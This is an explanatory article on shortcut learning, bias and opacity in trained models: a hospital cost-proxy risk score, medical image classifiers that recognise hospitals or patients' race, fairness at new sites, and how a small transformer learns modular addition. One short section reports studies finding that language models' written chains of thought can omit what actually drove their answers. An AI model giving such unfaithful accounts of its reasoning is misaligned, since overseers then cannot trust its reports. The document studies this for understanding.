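# Whether learning AI systems develop obscure or prejudicial internal reasoning, and what the studies show

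## What it means for a trained model's reasoning to be obscure or prejudicial

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Programmers write a training procedure that learns the rule connecting the two from examples, rather than writing the rule themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. This raises the concern that a model's reasoning may be obscure, in that people cannot follow how it reaches its outputs, or prejudicial, in that it relies on attributes such as race or gender that have no proper place in the task. Researchers have looked for both problems in systems ranging from small image classifiers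 to large language models.

### How training selects a process

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a simple linear model that predicts a person's salary from their age and years of schooling. It multiplies each variable by its own weight and adds the results. The model is easy to interpret because each weight applies to only one variable.

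For a given input, each layer of a deep neural network computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as a word, a digit or a trait, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition. A network can have billions of weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to a single variable. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is the wrong term, since researchers can inspect every weight and operation. The difficulty is connecting those numbers with the concepts people care about.

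Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer (the label) and computes a penalty, the loss, that grows with the error. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the procedure moves each weight a little that way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η the size of the step. Over many examples this drives down the average loss, or risk:

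R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is the input, Y the label, f(X) the model's output and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. The formula has no term for how the model gets from X to f(X), so two models with the same outputs have the same risk even if they compute those outputs differently.

Many models often reach nearly the same low risk. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on examples held back from training. Their simplest case is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 a day with a five-day infection gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with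 a ten-day infection. In their simulation, two such pairs fitted the early data identically but predicted epidemic peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting point of the fitting determined which pair it produced.

The same thing happens in language models, where it can involve prejudice. D'Amour's team trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times, then adapted each copy twenty times to the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Only the random seeds differed. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team then gave them sentences in which one candidate noun was a profession and the wording alone settled the answer, and measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the prediction. The correlation between that change and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another, so models with nearly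 the same accuracy differed in how far they followed occupational stereotypes.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the insides of two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so every neuron's behaviour can be displayed as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and was orderly inside, with close to one component for each regularity in the picture. The other was trained the standard way, by adjusting the network in small steps to reduce the loss. It split single regularities into disconnected pieces and tangled unrelated ones together. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes that this happens because few of the networks that solve a given problem are orderly inside.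 The evidence is from a toy domain, and Kumar and colleagues present its extension to large models as a hypothesis.

The near-optimal models for a task are together called the Rashomon set. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the differences among them to choices made while building the model, noise in the data, and chance events in training such as the starting weights. Models in the set can make conflicting predictions about the same person, and they often yield conflicting explanations of which inputs mattered, according to the systematic review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). An explanation that is correct for one model may therefore be wrong for another with the same score.

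### Obscure, biased, prejudicial

Internal reasoning is the computation inside a model that turns an input into an output, whether or not any of it appears in writing. The term does not imply that the model thinks as people do. Internal reasoning is obscure to the extent that people cannot follow it from the model's outputs or from its own explanation. Obscurity also depends on the tools available, so a process that nobody can follow today may become understandable with better tools, even if the model has not changed.

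A bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input. A spam filter that marks down messages in capital letters has a bias, and probably a useful one. Medical researchers often include more in the definition. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, for instance, defines algorithmic bias as differences in a model's results or performance that may lead to different allocation or outcomes between subgroups. The first definition lets researchers measure whether an attribute shifts decisions without judging whether it should.

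Calling a bias prejudicial is a judgement that it treats people differently by group without a good reason related to the task. For example, a model may properly estimate a higher stroke risk for an older patient, but an applicant's race is no reason to refuse a job interview.

Neither obscurity nor prejudice implies the other. Researchers needed considerable work to decode small networks that add numbers, but these networks make no decisions about people and so can't treat anyone unfairly. A lender's rule to reject everyone from a certain postcode is easy to understand but may well be prejudicial. X-ray classifiers whose activations encode the patient's race raise questions of both obscurity and prejudice.

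### A prejudicial score that was easy to state

Health systems in the United States use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its training target and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider their patients who scored above the 55th.

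The team compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The team then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

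The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the health system used the prediction as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as likely causes. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate Black patients' needs, and this forecast was accurate. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

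Whether the score was prejudicial depends on what it was meant to do. It was nearly unbiased as a forecast of spending, and Obermeyer and colleagues grant that a programme meant partly to cut costs had some reason to want such a forecast. But the programme's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and low past spending is no reason to rank a sick person lower for that purpose. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies the case as label bias, the use of a biased proxy for the thing one wants to predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

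The results changed when the team trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The algorithm simply ranked people by what they were likely to cost, and nobody had to interpret its weights to find or reduce this bias.

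### A toy classifier with a shortcut

A model can reach a correct label through a prejudicial process. It can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The bias checklist describes a stroke model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury as predictors. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who see doctors often.

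The following example illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers. Suppose a clinic wants a classifier to identify which feverish patients have a serious infection, and half of these patients have one. A blood test is right for 90% of patients. The training patients all live in a town where seriously ill people call an ambulance, and arrival by ambulance is right for 95% of them. Each cue is equally accurate for patients with and without a serious infection, and the two cues' errors are independent. Of 1,000 training patients, both cues are then right for 855, only the ambulance for 95, only the blood test for 45, and neither for 5.

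The cues conflict for 140 patients, and the ambulance cue is correct for 95 of them. The most accurate classifier using both cues would therefore follow the ambulance cue whenever they conflict, which means ignoring the blood test. Training favours this shortcut because it has the lower loss. Testing on patients from the same town would confirm the 95% accuracy.

Now the clinic also takes patients from a village that has no ambulance service. No villager arrives by ambulance, so the classifier marks every villager as healthy. Among 800 townspeople and 200 villagers, half of each group infected, the results are:

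| Patients | Correct by ambulance | Correct by blood test |
|---|---|---|
| 800 from the town | 760 (95%) | 720 (90%) |
| 200 from the village | 100 (50%) | 180 (90%) |
| All 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 900 (90%) |

The classifier misses all 100 infected patients in the village, but the overall fall in accuracy, from 95% to 86%, could be mistaken for ordinary degradation. The bias is prejudicial even though place of residence is not an input, because living in a village is no reason to go untreated. If the town lost its ambulances too, accuracy would drop to 50% for everyone and the gap between the groups would close.

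In this example, the classifier learns the shortcut because the shortcut scores better on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification, where the training data doesn't favor one solution over another. If both cues had been right 95% of the time, following either one would have given the same loss, and the random seed could have determined which one the classifier used.

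### Three grades of evidence

Anyone can work out which cue matters when there are only two, but in a model with billions of weights, researchers have to infer it. Their evidence comes in three grades.

The easiest evidence to obtain is a change in the model's output when its input changes. A researcher changes the ambulance entry in a patient's record, leaves the blood test alone and runs the classifier again. If the output changes, the entry affects decisions, at least for the records tested. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it also doesn't show how the model gets from input to output. Edits can also change more than intended. For example, a different name on a job application may suggest a different race, social class and age. A finding of no effect applies only to the edits tried. Still, the method supports a causal claim, while comparing accuracy between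 groups is not enough to do so because groups differ in many ways. Obermeyer and colleagues began with such a comparison, and could explain it only because they knew the training target and could train models on other targets.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. If a probe can recover a patient's age from the activations of the infection classifier, those activations contain information about age, but the classifier may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Training a probe also requires labelled examples of the property, so researchers can use probes to detect only properties they have already thought to look for.

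Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by intervening, which means changing an input or an activation to see whether the output changes. The third grade of evidence comes from changing activations. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is", copies some of its activations, and pastes them into a second run on "the capital of France is". If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the difference between the two countries. This shows that the model uses the information, and roughly where. It does not reveal the parts of the computation that both runs share, such as whatever makes the answer a city. Altered activations can also put a network into states that training never produced, where it may behave oddly, and researchers disagree about whether some refined versions of the technique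 give illusory results. A convincing account of a mechanism should also predict what the model will do in untested cases.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

Large language models seem to offer a quicker way to examine internal reasoning, because many of them write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. This text can shape the answer, since the model takes in its own earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. But the internal reasoning is the pass through the model's layers that produces each word, and the text is only the output. A model can write a sound argument for a conclusion even when it reached that conclusion because of a detail in the prompt that the argument doesn't mention.

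Sharkey and colleagues note that reading a chain of thought makes no direct use of the model's internals. They cite several studies in which the text was not entirely faithful, meaning it did not fully report what drove the answer. A model can therefore write a readable chain of thought while its internal reasoning stays obscure. Researchers usually measure the gap between the two by changing an input and checking whether the text mentions the change.

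### Whether capability makes it worse

Obscurity and prejudice might become more or less serious as models grow more capable. The two need separate assessment because a model could become harder to follow and fairer at the same time.

There are arguments on both sides about whether reasoning becomes less obscure or prejudicial as models become more capable. Kumar and colleagues describe widespread optimism that internal representations improve along with performance as models and data grow, and challenge it with the two skull networks. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that larger models trained on more data cope better with unfamiliar images. They also retrained a large image classifier 30 times from the same pretrained starting point. Accuracy varied little between copies on ordinary test images, but at least ten times as much on some kinds of corrupted image. They suggest that, as models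 grow, this kind of variation may account for more of the improvement still to be made. Neither team measured obscurity or prejudice across a series of increasingly capable models, which would be needed to answer the question.

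## Medical image classifiers that read the hospital and the patient's race

Real image classifiers have learned shortcuts like the one in the invented ambulance example. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared how a deep neural network and an older type of system, a Fisher vector classifier, label photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. Both recognised horses accurately. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a small line of text in a corner, and the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on that tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer switched from car to horse.

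Psychologists call this the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Ordinary testing could not reveal that the classifier relied on the tags, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

The team found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output score among the pixels of the input. The method starts with an ordinary run of the model, which fixes how much each neuron contributes to each neuron in the next layer. It then works backwards. It treats the output score as the total relevance, gives each neuron in the last layer a share in proportion to its contribution, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

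R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance already assigned to neuron j in the later layer, and z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j. The fraction is neuron i's share of the total input to neuron j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the model's output.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and neurons A and B contributed 6 and 4. Three quarters of A's input came from pixel 1 and one quarter from pixel 2, so pixel 1 receives 4.5 of A's 6 and pixel 2 receives 1.5. One quarter of B's input came from pixel 2 and three quarters from pixel 3, so pixel 2 receives 1 of B's 4 and pixel 3 receives 3. The totals for the three pixels are 4.5, 2.5 and 3, which add up to the original score of 10. Colouring each pixel by its total produces a heat map of the image.

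A heat map shows which pixels affected a classifier's output, but not which property of those pixels did. A bright patch over a lung on the heat map could reflect a lesion or just the exposure of the film. The cut-and-paste tests are therefore stronger evidence about the horse classifier than the heat maps that prompted them.

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is also slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the work by shrinking the maps to a common size and having an algorithm group similar ones. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two centred on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The same analysis found a shortcut in the neural network that the team had missed when inspecting its maps by eye. The network accepts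 only square images, so the software pads the edges of other shapes. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised where an image came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections would predict the label.

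Studies of such classifiers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Research on pneumonia had already shown how much a model can gain from recognising the hospital. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A model that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test.

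DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether COVID-19 detectors had the same problem. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore built a representative network and varied it, eventually auditing hundreds of models.

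They assembled two datasets. The first followed common practice: its negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, and its positives came from a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The second was meant to be cleaner, with 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive images from hospitals in the same region.

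Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one set of networks and 0.70 for the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. The result for the Valencia data surprised the team, who had expected images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts.

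The team tested two innocent explanations for the drop in accuracy at a new hospital. The first was that the network was too complex and had fitted irrelevant detail, but simpler models, including a logistic regression on ready-made image features, showed the same drop. The second was that the two datasets posed different tasks, because X-rays chosen for publication are more likely to show visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained after the team relabelled the Valencia images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

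### How the team identified the cues

To find out what the networks were using, the team first made heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It takes a reference image x′ from the COVID-negative training images and gradually blends it into the image under study, x. At each stage it measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel:

φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i]

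The score φ_i for pixel i is an average over many reference images and many blending levels α between 0 and 1. Maps of these scores sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right.

The team then trained other networks to redraw COVID-negative images to look positive, and positive images to look negative. A companion network was trained to tell the redrawn images from real ones. To discourage needless changes, training also penalized the redrawing networks when converting an image to the other class and back did not return the original. The redrawing networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed the left-right markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19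 detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class, so the changes covered most of what the detectors relied on.

Redrawing an image changes many things at once, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited single features by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about one half (from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds). The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5, though the detector still classified the image as negative. Because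 these figures come from individual images, they show that the cues affect the output but not how often they change a diagnosis.

Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. A chest X-ray looks different depending on whether the beam passes through the body from front to back or from back to front. In the Valencia dataset, 58.1% of the images in the positive collection were front-to-back, compared with 4.7% in the negative one. Networks could identify the beam's direction and the patient's sex about as well in the outside data as in their own. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still do well on an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They inferred this from the size of the drop in performance on outside data and from the shortcuts that carry over, because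 they could not measure the genuine part directly.

Those networks were reconstructions, but *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports similar results for three published COVID-19 detectors, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVIDNet. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on the test images of COVIDx, a public collection, but they misclassified many outside images and could not separate the classes in realistic hospital data. Clinicians reviewed 500 heat maps and found that the models commonly focused on bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19.

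These detectors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that doctors likely used them rarely or never, because COVID-19 was usually diagnosed with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Shortcuts in contrast and sharpness

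Cropping out the markers and keeping only the lungs doesn't remove every cue to the hospital, as Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. X-ray machines and their software produce images with different contrast and sharpness, and these differences affect the whole image, including the lungs. Developers can't simply delete this cue, because disease also appears as differences in contrast.

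The team built detectors for these shortcuts. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings into two halves and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. Since neither half showed any disease, a network that learned to separate them could only be using that change. The team then tested each detector on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectors could barely tell the two groups apart, as expected without a shortcut, and separated them perfectly once the team added one.

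On COVIDx, the detectors separated COVID-positive from COVID-negative images with an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, although they had never learned anything about the disease. On three collections curated by medical professionals, they stayed between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained two COVID-19 classifiers, one on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford images, and measured their AUCs on each one's own test set and on the other three collections:

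| Training data | Own test set | Wisconsin | Valencia | US multi-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with a perfect score on its own test set was close to useless on images from elsewhere, while the one with a mediocre score kept nearly all of its accuracy. A developer who chose between them using those test scores would have picked the wrong one. The gap came from how the images had been collected, which fits the finding of DeGrave and colleagues that changing the type of model made little difference. But a classifier that passes tests for reliance on contrast and sharpness could still rely on other cues that weren't tested.

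Artificially generated X-rays may bring the problem back. Zhang and colleagues found that the contrast detector could distinguish real images from convincing synthetic ones almost perfectly. A developer who added synthetic images of sick patients to a dataset could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

### Race in images where experts see no sign of it

A classifier that relies on a hospital's markers makes errors that need not be related to who the patient is. Prejudice is a greater concern if the classifier can recognise the patient's race, which radiologists have generally assumed is almost impossible from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to recognise race from such images, using patients' self-reported race as the label. They treat race as a social category, not a biological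 one.

The three main chest X-ray datasets covered about 209,000 patients. The networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on new images from their training dataset and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. Results for Asian and White patients were similar, though the AUC for Asian patients fell as low as 0.91 on outside data. Networks could also separate Black from White patients in chest CT scans, with an AUC of 0.96 on data from the training source and 0.87 to 0.90 on outside data. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81. Unlike the COVID-19 detectors, whose performance collapsed on outside data, these networks still performed well there, so a marker peculiar to one hospital is an unlikely explanation.

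The team considered whether the networks were recognising something else that differs between racial groups. They trained simple models to predict race from that other information alone:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

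None of these comes close to the results from the images. Restricting the test to patients with no abnormal finding also made little difference, and the networks kept AUCs of 0.94 or more after the team clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that the clipping may have left some bone visible. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, so disease patterns may have contributed more than the other checks suggest.

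Next they degraded the images, keeping only the fine texture in some and only the coarse structure, such as the outline of the chest, in others. Networks still predicted race well from the fine texture when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. They also did well with only the coarse structure until the blurring became severe. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80. In most cases the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole.

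The team could not find any particular feature or region that carried the information. This is a strong form of obscurity, because specialists with full access to the networks and the images can easily check the answers but cannot say what they depend on. In the degraded-image tests, the team trained separate networks on the filtered images, so the results show that fine texture alone is enough to predict race, but not that the original networks used it.

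Networks may be predicting race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. Experiments in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* suggested this for ultrasound videos of the heart, from which networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study of 1,296 patients in which the AUC for race from chest X-rays was only 0.66, though they suspect that its training method was responsible. They also grant that a combination of known features could explain part of their own result. Their simple models used patients' records, and a network may be able to estimate body build or disease from an image in finer detail than those records contain.

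### Whether disease classifiers use what they encode

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the networks' accuracy shows that the images contain information about race. A network trained to detect disease might not extract that information, or might extract it without it affecting the diagnosis. The paper nevertheless concludes that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different races, while stating that it established no new disparities. This conclusion combines the finding that networks can recognise race with earlier findings that X-ray classifiers perform unequally across races, but the ability to recognise race may not cause the unequal performance.

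*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on cases where a model wrongly labels a patient healthy, because that patient may go untreated. Gichoya and colleagues summarise the earlier research as showing that such classifiers would wrongly clear more Black and female patients than White and male ones.

Such a gap can arise even if the classifier makes no use of race. Suppose a disease is easier to see in older people, and a classifier detects 90% of cases in patients over 60 and 60% in younger patients, whatever their race. If 80% of the sick patients in group A are over 60, but only 40% in group B, the classifier finds 84% of the cases in group A and 72% in group B. The whole difference comes from age. The outcome may still be unfair to group B, but removing information about race from the model would not reduce the gap.

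Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried to separate these possibilities using two of the chest X-ray datasets from the race study. One method was to resample the test patients so that the groups were similar in characteristics such as age and disease prevalence. This narrowed the gap in error rates, as it would in the invented example, but did not close it.

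They also trained a probe to predict race from the activations of a network built to detect disease. A probe can succeed even if the network does not use race, so they added two other checks. They trained networks to predict disease, sex and race together for comparison, and they checked whether the directions in the activations that separate sick from healthy patients also separate the races. If the directions for disease and race are unrelated, the disease prediction can make little use of race.

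A more direct test is to compare models that encode an attribute to different degrees and measure whether the stronger encoders are also less fair. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this method and applies it first to chest X-rays and then to skin conditions. If fairness does not change with encoding, the attribute is probably not the shortcut behind the fairness gap. If fairness falls as encoding increases, that is reason to suspect the attribute, although training a model to encode less of it can also make the model worse at recognizing the disease.

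### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for this relationship on a larger scale, using six chest X-ray datasets from around the world as well as skin and eye images. They found that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts, and that models that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. This is the best support here for Gichoya and colleagues' concern, since these models were trained to detect disease, not race.

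Developers can correct such differences during training, for example by giving more weight to the groups on which a model does badly, or by penalising it for encoding the attribute. Yang and colleagues found that, on new patients from the training hospitals, these corrections made models about as fair as they could be without losing accuracy. This advantage did not hold at other hospitals, where models that had been among the fairest often no longer were.

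The invented example suggests one reason. A developer could close the gap between groups A and B by making the classifier diagnose disease more readily in group B, which compensates for group B's younger patients. At a hospital where the sick patients in both groups are equally old, the same correction would create a gap in the opposite direction. Fairness measured at one hospital depends partly on that hospital's patients, just as the measured accuracy of the COVID-19 detectors depended partly on their image collections.

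Yang and colleagues also found that models encoding less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. Developers can measure how much a model encodes before they know where it will be used. The finding seems to conflict with the view of Gichoya and colleagues that efforts to make imaging models blind to race are unlikely to succeed, because the information is spread through the whole image, but both can be true if removing some of the information is enough to make a model fairer. Gichoya and colleagues would rather have developers test for racial bias and design models for equal outcomes, which requires hospitals to record patients' race alongside their images.

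### Foundation models and present practice

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images that developers then adapt to particular tasks. This training often uses no diagnostic labels, so it does not favour signs of disease over other patterns in the images. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares one such model with a conventionally trained network, using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The foundation model's activations differed more between men and women, and between racial groups, than the conventional network's did. Male and female patients were clearly separated along each of the four main directions in which the foundation model's activations varied, but the conventional network showed no obvious separation.

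*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a foundation model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, at estimating patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays, chosen so that all groups were equally represented. A simple probe on the model's activations did better than the radiologists. The study also found consistent demographic bias in the model's diagnoses across data from several countries. Every product built on a foundation model can inherit its encoding of patient characteristics, but whether the product uses that encoding is a separate question. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats encoding and use as distinct quantities to measure.

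Models that read images other than chest X-rays also lose accuracy at new sites. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* notes that most kidney imaging models are trained on one hospital's patients and often do worse at others. One MRI model, trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners, was less accurate on images from other manufacturers' scanners. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models mostly still detected more than 85% of cases at outside sites, but some lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. Training on images from several centres reduced the losses, and in one case adding synthetic images raised the AUC at outside sites from 0.836 to 0.933. The systematic review recommends that hospitals test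 a model on their own patients before using it, even if it has already passed an external test.

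## How neural networks learned to add

Addition, unlike medical diagnosis, leaves no room for prejudice and has a correct method that everyone knows, so researchers can use it to study obscure reasoning on its own. They have worked out how several trained networks add, and the networks' methods differ from the one taught in school.

### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113 and then worked out the algorithm it used. In addition modulo 113, the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, as a clock starts again after twelve hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a transformer, the design behind most large language models. Its attention component combines information from different positions in the input, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes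 the result with 512 neurons. The network took two numbers, a and b, and returned a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used the rest to test whether it had learned to add or had only memorised examples.

The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around at 113 happens automatically because a full turn ends where it began. The network calculates the coordinates of the combined angle from those of the separate angles:

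cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last set of weights compares the combined angle with the angle of each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest score.

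A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78). To add them, the first formula gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at about 103°, which is the angle of the number 2. This is correct, since 3 + 6 = 9, and 9 is 2 modulo 7. The candidates score as follows:

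| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding the scores for k = 2 widens the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

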